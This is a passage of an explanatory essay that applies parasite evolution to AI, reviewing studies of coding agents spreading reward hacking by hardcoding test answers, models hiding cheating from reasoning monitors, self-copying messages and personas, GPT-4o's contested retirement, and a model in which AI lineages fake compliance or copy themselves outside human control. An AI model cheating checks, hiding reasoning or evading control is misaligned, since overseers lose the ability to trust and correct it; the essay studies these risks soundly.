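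Small populations are vulnerable even without a reservoir. If host density becomes too low to sustain the infection only when twenty hosts are left, a bad winter could kill those survivors. In a small, crowded population, the infection may also kill every host before it dies out. The last known members of *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian tree snail, died in captivity in 1996 after a single-celled parasite infected them.

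Some parasites sterilise their hosts instead of killing them. Sterilisation does not shorten an infection, so it does not appear in the denominator of R₀, and the parasite avoids the usual disadvantage of doing more harm. In *Playing by different rules*, O'Keefe and Antonovics (2002) found in models that such parasites often evolve to be highly virulent, which pushes them and sometimes their hosts towards extinction. Lower virulence can evolve if hosts live in separate places, because a parasite that sterilises the hosts around it then has fewer to infect.

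### Parasites made of code

Parasites can also evolve without biochemistry. In the Tierra simulation, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a shared memory. They competed for space and processor time, and the system deleted old and faulty programs when the memory filled up. Random changes to the code made the programs vary. Ray wrote only the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and the parasites evolved from it.

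Programs only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost the instructions for copying and had to use those of a neighbouring program, but they could reproduce faster because they were shorter. These parasites harmed their hosts by taking up space, without damaging the hosts' code. Some of the longer programs evolved resistance. Others, which Ray called hyper-parasites, made parasites spend their processor time copying the hyper-parasite instead of themselves.

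Parasites could evolve in Tierra because its rules let programs run each other's code but not overwrite it. If programs could have run only their own code, a program without copying instructions would have left no descendants. The simulation therefore supports the limited claim that selection can produce parasites wherever one replicator can use another's means of reproduction.

### The conditions behind the findings

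| Finding | Conditions it depends on | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Parasites evolve intermediate virulence | More harm brings more transmission or slower recovery, but with diminishing returns; the host's death cuts transmission short; strains compete long enough for R₀ to decide the outcome | Virulence may keep rising, or disappear if harm brings no advantage |
| Vertical transmission favours mild or helpful partners | The partner's reproduction depends on that of its own host, and it cannot gain by harming hosts that lack it | A costly partner may spread, as *Wolbachia* did at first |
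| Related strains exploit a host less | Close relatives fill each host, and exploiting it more leaves less for all of them | Unrelated strains may ruin a host that all of them need |
| Sanctions favour helpful partners | The host can detect what each partner delivers and controls something the partner needs to reproduce; few enough cheats escape | Cheats may spread, or partners may evolve to manipulate the host's response |
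| Mutualist lineages seldom become lasting parasites | Not firmly established; probably, partners continue to do better when their hosts do | Partners may leave the host or exploit it |
| Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts | Transmission falls as hosts become scarce; there is no reservoir; the host population is large; harm shortens infections | The host may go extinct |
| Parasites evolve among simple copiers | Copying produces variants, and some can use others' means of reproduction | Variants that cannot copy themselves disappear |

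## Whether AI populations meet the conditions behind those findings

Biologists can sometimes predict whether a parasite will become milder from how it reaches new hosts and what it loses when a host dies. Such a prediction can be applied to AI only if similar conditions exist in the AI population. The table compares the biological conditions with their closest AI counterparts, treating the people and firms that run AI systems as the hosts.

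| Condition in biology | AI counterpart | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The partner reproduces only when its own host does | A firm's agent gets more copies only when that firm grows | Seldom; in-house agents come close, but vendors sell to unrelated firms |
| Harm brings more transmission, with diminishing returns | Exploiting users brings more use or income | Plausible, but the shape of the relationship is unknown |
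| A host's death costs the parasite new infections | Ruining a customer costs the system other customers | Weakly, unless other customers hear about it |
| Close relatives fill each host | Copies of one system have a customer to themselves | Often in firms, seldom in the competition for people's attention |
| The host detects cheating and controls what the partner needs | Users and developers notice harm and can end support | Control is strong for hosted models; detection is poor for hidden harm |
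| Transmission falls as hosts become scarce, and there is no reservoir | AI systems lose the means of copying as people become fewer | For now, though perhaps only after a delay |
| Some variants can use others' means of reproduction | Text or behaviour spreads by getting agents or people to copy it | Yes, in experiments |

### Growing with a firm or spreading between firms

If an accounting firm builds an agent and shares it with nobody, the number of copies grows only as the firm does. The agent's transmission is therefore vertical, like that of a symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring. A commercial assistant that spreads among thousands of unrelated firms is transmitted horizontally.

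Under the rule for parasites that spread both ways, F(1 − ℓ) + h > 1, an agent can spread even though it holds back every firm that uses it. Suppose that firms using an agent grow to only 0.8 times the size of similar firms without it (F = 0.8), and that a tenth of their new offices do without the agent (ℓ = 0.1). Growth within firms then contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the agent would decline if it spread in no other way. But if every two firms using it also lead, on average, one unrelated firm to adopt it (h = 0.5), the total is 1.22 and the agent spreads.

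Horizontal transmission can also favour helpful systems. If firms copy whichever competitors are growing fastest, an agent that helps its firm grow will spread to other firms. This requires that adopters judge by growth rather than by a sales demonstration, and that the agent caused the growth.

AI systems also differ from most parasites in where new copies come from. A rabbit with myxomatosis is a source of infection, so its death ends the spread from it. New copies of an AI assistant come from its vendor. If the assistant ruins one of 10,000 customers who all pay the same amount, the vendor loses a ten-thousandth of its income and can still supply the rest. The loss is larger only if other customers learn what happened and leave too.

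Competition among AI systems can either increase or reduce how much they exploit users. When vendors compete to become a firm's only supplier, the firm can replace a bad one. When several apps share one person's attention, an app that holds back leaves more for its rivals. In the earlier model of strains that share a host, *n* unrelated strains with equal shares settle at a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of the maximum exploitation, which is two thirds for three strains and nine tenths for ten. A single app would not face this pressure from rivals, but its user would have no alternative to switch to.

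### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can pass between AI agents much faster than firms change suppliers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on the spread of reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to get round the tests and to report any task it could not complete. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that, for example, recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.

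When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat only partly kept other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

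Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was told to cheat, and the record did not mark any code as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After the start, cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned, so the gap may be partly due to some problems prompting more cheating anyway. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause.

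This is contagion of behaviour, not selection among AI systems, because the agents' weights stayed fixed and cheats did not leave more copies of themselves than honest agents did. With agents as the population, the selection term in the Price equation would be zero.

The cheat itself is a better candidate for the thing that multiplies, since agents imitated it more than honest work. Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mostly within the same conversation. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, against 32 percent for those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Selection could act on such cheating if firms kept the teams with the best test results and reused their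 records or prompts, but Vaid did not test this.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, came closer to selection. They arranged agents in chains and handed on only code that had passed a test, whether honestly or by cheating, so honest attempts that failed were not handed on.

A little algebra shows when cheating will grow under such a filter. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier submissions, of which a small share *x* are cheats. Its chance of seeing one cheat is about *kx*. If it then cheats successfully with probability θ, and agents who see no cheats pass honestly with probability *u*, the share of cheats among the next passing submissions is about

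kθx / u

Cheating grows when *kθ*/*u* is above 1. With five examples and a θ of 0.1, it shrinks if agents can solve 80 percent of problems honestly, but doubles at each step if they can solve 25 percent. The experiments followed this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks, but cheating persisted in several chains on hard tasks.

In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased after the original cheater had left, and the justifications agents wrote into the code became more frequent and persuasive. Selection may have favoured persuasive justifications, or the model may tend to add explanations whenever it rewrites code. Susceptibility varied with the setting. After seeing ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4 percent. But in Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model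 was susceptible and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

Longer-lasting inheritance is possible but hard to achieve. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one setting, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, keeping only their files. Many messages kept spreading but lost their original content. One started out promoting American dominance and ended up being about the Linux system the agents ran on. The messages that stayed intact tended to include a request to copy them word for word.

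The experimenters ran the selection themselves, scoring messages by how well they spread and having a language model write variants of the best. Even so, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Text can therefore reproduce through agents, much as Tierra's parasites reproduced by using their neighbours' code, but the agents were easy to protect.

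### Switching, retraining and withdrawal

Customers can switch away from an AI system that harms them, and developers can retrain or withdraw it. A developer has more power over a model on its own servers than a soybean plant has over its bacteria. The plant can starve only the nodules on its own roots, whereas a company can remove a model from every customer on the same day. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the versions that customers fine-tuned from it.

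Nobody has that power over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Even withdrawing a closed model usually stops its use without destroying the lineage. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete a retired model completely, and that some retired models keep running behind the scenes.

Sanctions also need to target the right systems. In some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, an AI coordinator decided which agents would get more work, and cheating could bias that choice in a cheating agent's favour. A coordinator that judges agents by the tests they pass also supports those that pass dishonestly. Code review reduced the number of cheats that got through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

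Retraining has no close parallel in legumes, because it changes the partner instead of starving it. It too depends on what the trainer can see. Vaid cites an experiment in which developers trained models against a monitor that read the models' reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which it had released in May 2024, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. An update in April 2025 had made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI reversed the update within days.

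OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these users had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". The company used their feedback to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported renewed protests, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

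The campaign continued without success. By 11 October 2026, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Some campaigners had asked OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least promise not to delete them, but the company had not replied. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of the last two general-purpose versions for 14 January 2027.

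According to VentureBeat, a critic named Terre argued that the campaign was itself evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. If so, it would resemble a symbiont that interferes with its host's sanctions. But some users had good reasons to want the model back. QbitAI mentions autistic users who relied on it to sort out their feelings and express themselves. It also mentions lawsuits that accuse the model of manipulating users emotionally, so GPT-4o may have been a mutualist for some people and a parasite for others.

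Neither view establishes natural selection. The restoration kept GPT-4o in use for six more months, and survival can count as leaving a copy, but this was one decision about one model. To show differential copying, someone would have to compare many models and find that those which inspire attachment stay in use longer. Heredity is clearer, since a restored model can have exactly the same weights. Some of GPT-4o's warmth may also have passed to its successors, but OpenAI put it there deliberately, so it belongs to the transmission term in the Price equation.

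OpenAI's choice of default model probably affected GPT-4o's share of use more than users' affection did. Petitioners objected that the 0.1 percent figure was misleading because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, and free users could not choose GPT-4o. A system can lose nearly all its use despite intense loyalty from a small group if the company that runs it makes another model the default.

### Spiral Personas

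*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas (characters that a language model plays in conversation) that seemed to use people to reproduce. Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand and found many users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being. Lopez named these characters Spiral Personas because many of them wrote about the spiral as a symbol.

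Users often helped the personas spread by posting "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", records from which a particular persona could resume. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a surge in April and a decline from August. Most began with GPT-4o. Effects on users ranged from preventing suicide to causing it, but Lopez judged most of the personas parasitic because they reinforced their users' false beliefs.

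The evidence for heredity is suggestive. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even with a newer model that users considered less receptive. But Lopez did not test ordinary mystical prompts for comparison, and thought almost any model would produce such a persona for someone who tried. In most cases the main themes seemed to have arisen independently, and some users were upset to find "their" insights elsewhere. Those personas may have been similar because they came from the same model rather than because one descended from another.

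Later laboratory work supports that explanation. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their artificially evolved messages often acquired themes of consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever cause they promoted. The models may associate these themes with ideas that spread. Or they may have learned the themes from the 2025 posts, which would be inheritance through training data, the explicit aim of many of the personas' manifestos.

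Differential copying has less support. Lopez did not count how many successors each seed produced, so we cannot tell whether seeds with certain traits produced more. The cases came largely from people who posted online and would rarely include a persona that helped somebody privately, so they cannot show how common harmful personas are. The decline after OpenAI removed GPT-4o suggests that the model's availability mattered more than competition among seeds.

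One commenter objected to calling the personas parasites, because many users may have thought they were helping a conscious being, which would make them misguided altruists. The commenter compared the account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's motives don't determine whether something is a parasite, since an ant infected by a fungus might feel happy too. That is right if "parasite" refers only to effects. But the commenter's point still matters for prediction, because people's beliefs about the seeds affect which ones they share.

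*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, tries to make the comparison testable. *Persona Parasitology* treats the pattern of text as the replicator and the persona as more like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely wish its user well while belonging to a pattern that spreads by harming users. The essay predicts that harm will depend on the route of transmission:

- A persona in a long private relationship should be fairly mild, because it needs the user to keep coming back.
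- One that spreads through its user's posts can do more harm, provided the user stays well enough to post.
- One that spreads through training data can do the most harm of these three, because the user has to upload the text only once.

The prediction about private relationships needs another assumption. A persona that stays with one user persists but does not spread to new users, so such personas become more common only if they last longer or users recommend them.

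The essay says that distinct strains suited to different routes and audiences should exist by late 2026. If the personas still looked much the same then, this would be evidence against strong selection. But differences might also fail to build up because, as the essay acknowledges, text patterns can recombine freely and the models they depend on change within months. A proper test would have to count variants by route and measure the harm each does.

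### Would AI systems spare their hosts?

Boudry argues by analogy that even AI systems that had escaped human control would probably not exterminate humanity, just as parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey. For parasites, the usual reason is that an infection runs out of new hosts before the last host dies.

Software does not necessarily meet that condition. A virus spreads more slowly as people become scarce and meet less often, but a program can reach the next computer just as easily when half the people nearby have gone. AI systems still need people to run power stations and replace broken machines. If too few people remained to do this, the AI population would eventually shrink as well, but perhaps too late. For example, if computers could run for a year without maintenance, a harmful population of AI systems could keep growing for that year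 while the people it needed were dying.

Extinction is also a high threshold for harm. The myxoma virus at first killed almost every European rabbit it infected, yet the species survived.

Boudry acknowledges one major exception: human hunters drove several species of large animals extinct. Boudry attributes this to human intelligence and technology, and adds that escaped AI systems would have to compete with well-behaved ones. But the hunters also had other food, so their numbers did not have to fall when one prey species declined. Alternative prey can have the same effect as a reservoir host that keeps a disease going. AI systems that could get electricity and repairs from other machines would be in a similar position. The hopeful argument would then depend on defence by other AI systems, not on the usual relation between parasites and hosts.

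The fearful argument assumes the opposite, that AI systems no longer need people. *Persona Parasitology* argues that once people play no part in transmission, selection no longer works against harming them. However, two agents can exchange a message that no human reads while people still pay for the computers and can turn them off. The argument requires AI systems to be independent of people at every stage, including power, hardware and repair. It also assumes that only dependence kept them from harming people, although developers may have built in other reasons not to.

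Even without selection against harm, selection would make harm more common only if it led to more copies or occurred together with something that did. Harm could lead to more copies if systems competed for electricity or if humans tried to delete them.

As evidence for its concern, the essay notes that many of the worst human pandemics came from other animals, where the germs had not depended on people. But people remember the infections that became pandemics and seldom hear about those that failed to spread. Some bacteria also lose the ability to live with a host and leave it. An AI population might not be able to leave people alone in that way if it still needed the same land and electricity as they do.

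### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

If neither partner could reproduce without the other, much of this conflict might disappear. Complex cells, for example, arose when simpler cells that had lived independently merged, and the descendants of those cells now reproduce together. Rainey (2023) proposes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI could undergo a similar transition.

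Society could start the process by creating conditions that make two partners reproduce as a unit. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on red and green bacteria. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an equal balance and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, mixtures of both colours remained, because selection among mixtures had outweighed the green bacteria's faster growth within each one. When the researchers instead chose wells at random, the green bacteria took over completely.

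For people and AI, the proposal has these requirements:

- People carry personal AI devices, probably because society requires it.
- A child's device receives its algorithms from the parents' devices.
- Pairs of people and devices differ in ways that affect how many children they have, and their children inherit those differences.

Selection among pairs would then favour devices that helped their carriers raise children. Rainey expects the partners to become more dependent on each other, until society no longer has to maintain the arrangement.

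Current systems do not meet these requirements. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) describes today's language models as persisting through retraining and updates without reproducing independently. These models can influence human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live, but this does not turn a person and a model into a reproducing unit. Such a unit would require AI lineages that replicate and form partnerships with people, or AI that children inherit as part of their development.

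The process would also be extremely slow, because it would depend on human generations. If a better device gave its carriers 5 percent more children, and every child inherited it, the device would take about 94 generations to spread from 1 to 50 percent of people, or more than 2,300 years at 25 years per generation. GPT-4o will have lasted less than three years from its release to the shutdown of its last general-purpose versions. Inheritance would also fail if a company updated every device at once, because the new traits would come from the company instead of the parents.

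A lineage that begins inside another can also become its parasite. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils, which began as an animal's own cells and now spread between animals. If people inherited AI from their parents, that would make this outcome less likely only as long as the AI could not spread better by other routes.

Shared reproduction would not guarantee that AI served people's interests as they see them. Evolutionary fitness is measured by number of descendants, so a device that pushed its carrier to have more children could spread even if it made the carrier miserable. Rainey also warns that someone could manipulate such a system, since the society that set the rules would decide which pairs of people and machines had the most children.

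## A model of AI systems that depend on human help

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's paper argued from natural selection without a model. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models and asked, "Why not apply them to the AI Darwinian process?" Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and Cowen could not see how the paper's verbal arguments supported such an extreme conclusion.

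Tyler Cowen, who issued a challenge to build a mathematical model of existential risk from AI, wanted any such model to include two ideas. People will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first. They can also offer AI systems contracts, as they do with employees, and stop investing in those that do no work. Cowen repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk, according to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*. The blog post *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* says that people worried about AI risk mostly ignored the challenge, partly because they suspected that a model has enough adjustable parts to "say anything".

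Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* provides much of what Cowen asked for. In their model, people give more help to AI systems that benefit them, and selection determines how often AI systems benefit people.

### Helping people as insurance

The population consists of AI "instances", each defined as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. In each generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an instance takes one of two actions. The aligned action is to provide a service to people, which uses up a fraction *c* of the resources the instance could have turned into copies. The self-directed action is to use all of those resources for copying. "Aligned" describes only what the instance does, whatever its goals. A lineage passes on its aligned share, the probability that each of its instances takes the aligned action.

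In a generation without a failure, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*). Instances of one lineage share weights, data and hardware, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. This happens with probability *p* in each generation. In the simplest case, AI systems cannot recover by themselves, and people restore every aligned instance and no others.

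Suppose that *p* is 0.02 and *c* is 0.05, so a shared failure occurs once in 50 generations on average and helping people reduces the number of copies an instance makes by 5 percent. Three lineages start at the same size and go through 49 ordinary generations and then a failure. Just before the failure, a wholly self-directed lineage is about 12 times as large as a wholly aligned one, and a lineage with an aligned share of 40 percent is 4.6 times as large. The failure wipes out the self-directed lineage. The mixed lineage loses the 60 percent of its instances that people do not restore, which leaves it 1.8 times as large as the wholly aligned one.

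The mixed lineage wins because growth compounds. A population's size is the product of its growth factors, so over many generations the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth outnumbers the rest. If *f* is the aligned share and hH is the number of copies that a restored instance leaves, this average is

p log(f × hH) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

It is largest when *f* = *p*/*c*, which is 0.4 here. So selection favours some help for people, even though in 98 percent of generations helping puts a system at a disadvantage and brings it no benefit.

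A lineage that did well on this measure would look risk-averse, even if no instance in it was. Cowen expected risk-averse AI systems to do too little work for people, but in this model they work for people only because they face risk. If selection instead favoured the highest average number of copies, it would favour helping only if a restored instance left about two and a half times as many copies as a self-directed one does in an ordinary generation.

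The best strategy for a lineage can therefore differ from the best strategy for an instance. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give an example in which the environment rewards one action in 80 percent of generations and another in the rest. An instance that always takes the more often rewarded action succeeds 80 percent of the time, while one that takes it 80 percent of the time and the other action 20 percent of the time succeeds only 68 percent of the time. Yet if only successful instances leave copies, the lineage that mixes the two actions grows faster in the long run.

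### Misdirected help and self-repair

People make mistakes about which systems have helped them, and AI systems may be able to recover partly by themselves. Lo and Zhao write *s* for targeting accuracy. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between the two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is 0 if people help at random and 1 if they never make a mistake. After a failure, an instance leaves hA copies without any help, and human restoration adds hH more. If people offer nothing except restoration, selection favours an aligned share of

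p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one.

Lo and Zhao call *p*/*c* the hedge. It is the insurance value of helping people, and it rises when failures are more frequent or helping takes fewer resources. They call the next term leakage, because it comes from restoration that reaches self-directed instances, which get the insurance without helping people. The last term is substitution, since a lineage that can repair itself needs less insurance from people. Leakage and substitution are both subtracted from the hedge and divided by *r*, so they grow quickly as targeting gets worse.

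The table keeps *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.05.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-restoration as a share of human capacity (hA/hH) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 40% |
| 90% | None | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 90% | About 23% or more | 0% |
| 100% | About 41% or more | 0% |
| About 78% or less | None | 0% |

AI systems would therefore stop helping long before they could do without people. With 90 percent accuracy, they would stop once they could do for themselves about a quarter of what people do for them.

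### Shared benefits and targeted rewards

Butler expected machines to be kind because they would need people. Suppose that one lineage needs people and improves public health, and that healthier people can maintain more computers. If people maintain all AI systems alike, every lineage gains in the same proportion, so the benefit doesn't change any lineage's share of the AI population. But the lineage that improved public health used resources to provide that service, so its share falls. With random targeting, selection favours an aligned share of zero, however much all the lineages would gain if all of them helped. Human restoration favours helpful systems because, like a soybean's sanctions against unhelpful bacteria, it treats helpful and unhelpful partners differently.

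People can also reward helpful systems in ordinary generations, for example with money, data or hardware. Let *B* be the size of the reward as a fraction of an instance's ordinary resources. Aligned instances receive it more often, so on average they gain *rB* more than self-directed ones. If *rB* is at least *c*, the reward makes up for the resources used in helping. An aligned instance then does at least as well as a self-directed one in ordinary generations and better after failures, so selection favours full alignment.

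Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a tendency to help relatives spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Targeting accuracy takes the place of relatedness.

Small rewards can be enough for full alignment. When helping costs 5 percent and people are 90 percent accurate, a reward of 6.25 percent is sufficient. A reward of 3 percent does not cover the cost, but it raises the favoured share from 28 to about 65 percent. For commercial AI systems, these rewards probably matter more than restoration, because customers pay every month and catastrophic failures are rare. But where customers cannot tell good advice from bad, *r* will be close to zero.

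### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can spend resources on repairing itself instead of on helping people. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours whichever kind of insurance gives the same protection for fewer resources, and switches abruptly from one to the other. In the example with 90 percent accuracy, a lineage spends about 1.4 percent of its resources on helping people. If self-repair becomes slightly more efficient than helping people, the lineage still spends about 1.4 percent on insurance, but all of it goes to self-repair.

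Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, each instance gets less as the population grows. Suppose self-restoration is initially 2 percent of what people provide per instance, which gives a favoured share of 25 percent. When the population has grown tenfold, self-restoration is 20 percent of what people provide per instance, and the favoured share is 3 percent. The share reaches zero after slightly more than elevenfold growth. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, the share eventually stays at zero. If it cannot, its growth has a limit, and alignment may return when failures shrink the population and each instance gets more help.

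How far this dilution applies depends on what has failed. Engineers can replace only a limited number of broken machines in a month, but one software patch repairs every copy of a program. Lo and Zhao treat restoration as unlimited in this way elsewhere in the paper.

Targeting can also fail on the human side. Finding out which systems help people takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting good behaviour, people who skip that effort do better than those who make it. Targeting is then a public good, and in the model the people who provide it gradually disappear.

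Targeting can survive if the people who target keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only once enough people do it. Suppose some people target perfectly and the rest help at random, with *p* and *c* as before and no self-restoration. Selection then favours no alignment at all until about 55 percent of people target. If those who target are only 90 percent accurate, the threshold rises to about 69 percent.

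Lo and Zhao model this as selection among humans who inherit their habits, which would take many human generations. But the free-rider problem can arise without heredity, because a firm that can read a competitor's audit for free has little reason to pay for its own. Institutions can solve the problem as they do for other public goods, by taxing everyone to pay for inspectors or by making audits a condition of sale. When a model runs on one company's servers, that company decides on most of the restoration, so free riding among millions of users matters less.

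### Whether it is enough for people

Selection settles on the aligned share that is best for AI lineages, and people may need more. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and both effects become larger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to these effects, the aligned share that people need is

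harm / (harm + benefit)

where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of self-directed and aligned activity. If they are equal, people need a share of 50 percent, and the 40 percent that selection favours under perfect targeting is too little. If the benefit is twice the harm, people need one third. Targeting accuracy must then be about 94 percent, although anything above 78 percent would be enough for selection to favour *some* alignment.

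In the model, the human population eventually declines to zero if selection favours AI systems that provide less than people need and those systems can multiply faster than people even without human help. If AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, people do not die out, because a shrinking human population restores fewer systems and failures reduce their number. Biologists give a similar explanation for why parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

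When AI systems are partly self-sufficient, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population can restore more AI systems. This makes helping people more worthwhile, and that help makes the human population grow. In one run, five failures in the first human generation slowed AI growth, and both populations then grew without limit. In another run from the same starting point, there was only one failure, AI systems multiplied before helping people became worthwhile, and the human population fell towards zero. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs.

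### Controls, and what happens when they end

At present people can restrict the AI systems they disapprove of. Lo and Zhao examine this separately, leaving out failures and rewards. In their model, people test every instance, misjudge 10 percent of them, and reduce the copies of any they judge to be self-directed. An instance loses 10 percent of its copies if it complies, 15 percent if it fakes compliance, and 20 percent if it copies itself outside human control.

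Genuine compliance does best if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. With a smaller penalty, ignoring the rules does better. With a larger one, faking does better, because people sometimes punish compliant instances by mistake but never punish fakers. At a penalty of 90 percent, a compliant instance leaves 0.819 times as many copies as an unrestricted self-directed one would, and a faker leaves 0.85 times as many. Better tests would help genuine compliance more than harsher penalties would. The result for large penalties assumes that faking always works, since any chance of catching fakers would expose them to those penalties too.

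People can impose penalties on AI systems only while they can manage without them. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao suppose that keeping this independence reduces reproduction and helps only when AI systems fail. If it reduces reproduction by 30 percent and failures occur in 3 percent of human generations, selection favours independence in only one person in ten. More reliable AI would therefore leave fewer people independent, which would weaken human control over AI.

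If controls end, the population starts to shift towards whatever the remaining human responses favour. Without targeting or rewards, and with a 5 percent penalty for helping still in place, the ratio of wholly aligned to wholly self-directed instances falls to about 8 percent of its starting value within 50 AI generations. If people continue to target their help, the change is much slower. In three simulated cases, selection favoured long-run aligned shares of 48, 20 and 38 percent, but the aligned share still averaged at least 87 percent over the first 50 generations after controls ended. The median time to come within five percentage points of the long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. Good behaviour soon after controls are relaxed would therefore be poor evidence that it will last.

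### Testing the assumptions

The slowness of selection is another reason not to use the model as a forecast. At two generations a year, 600 generations would take 300 years. In the opening example, if the 40 percent lineage began at one hundredth the size of the wholly aligned one, it would need at least 380 generations on average to catch up. Developers would redesign their AI systems hundreds of times in that period. The model is better at predicting what a shared failure would eliminate, because that happens in a single generation.

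Lo and Zhao also assume that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help people while others do not. But copies of one model often behave alike, and the agents in Vaid's networks imitated their neighbours' cheating. An appendix models the opposite extreme, where all instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation. A lineage then cannot hedge by having only some of its instances help, and selection favours either full alignment or none.

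With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.05, coordinated lineages become fully aligned under perfect targeting if self-restoration is at most about 9 percent of human capacity. Even if they cannot restore themselves at all, they need a targeting accuracy of about 92.5 percent, so they never become fully aligned at 90 percent. Coordination is therefore better for people than independence in the most favourable case, where it raises the aligned share from 40 to 100 percent, but worse in the less favourable cases, where it removes the alignment that independent instances would have shown.

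The hedge requires people to restore some instances of a lineage and not others. A provider that recovers from an outage normally restarts its model for every customer, whether the instances were good or bad. Selective restoration is easier to imagine if each firm decides whether to switch its own agent back on and remembers how useful it was.

The model also assumes that AI systems follow an inherited policy and neither plan nor learn. It treats a lineage that would stop helping once it could manage alone as identical to one that would keep helping, because both have the same aligned share until that point. Brennan and colleagues study agents that learn from experience, both when people reward good conduct and when they reward finishing the task. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo learned good conduct, but the more experience an agent has accumulated, the more such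 training this takes, provided the agent does not forget. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AI systems that design their successors, which may have little in common with them. Average fitness can then fall over time, and if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness, selection favours deception along with real ability.

The crudest part of the model is that it measures how well people are doing by how fast their population grows. People in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones. The model would count an AI system as harmful if it made people healthier and wealthier while the population shrank.

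A model with free parameters might support any conclusion, so Lo and Zhao tested theirs on 400,000 random combinations of parameters, drawn from ranges they considered illustrative and assuming no self-restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for people in 2.4 percent of the combinations. The figure was 36.4 percent with a 20 percent reward for helpful systems, and 99.7 percent with the combination of more frequent failures, better targeting, help that took fewer resources to provide, and a lower requirement.

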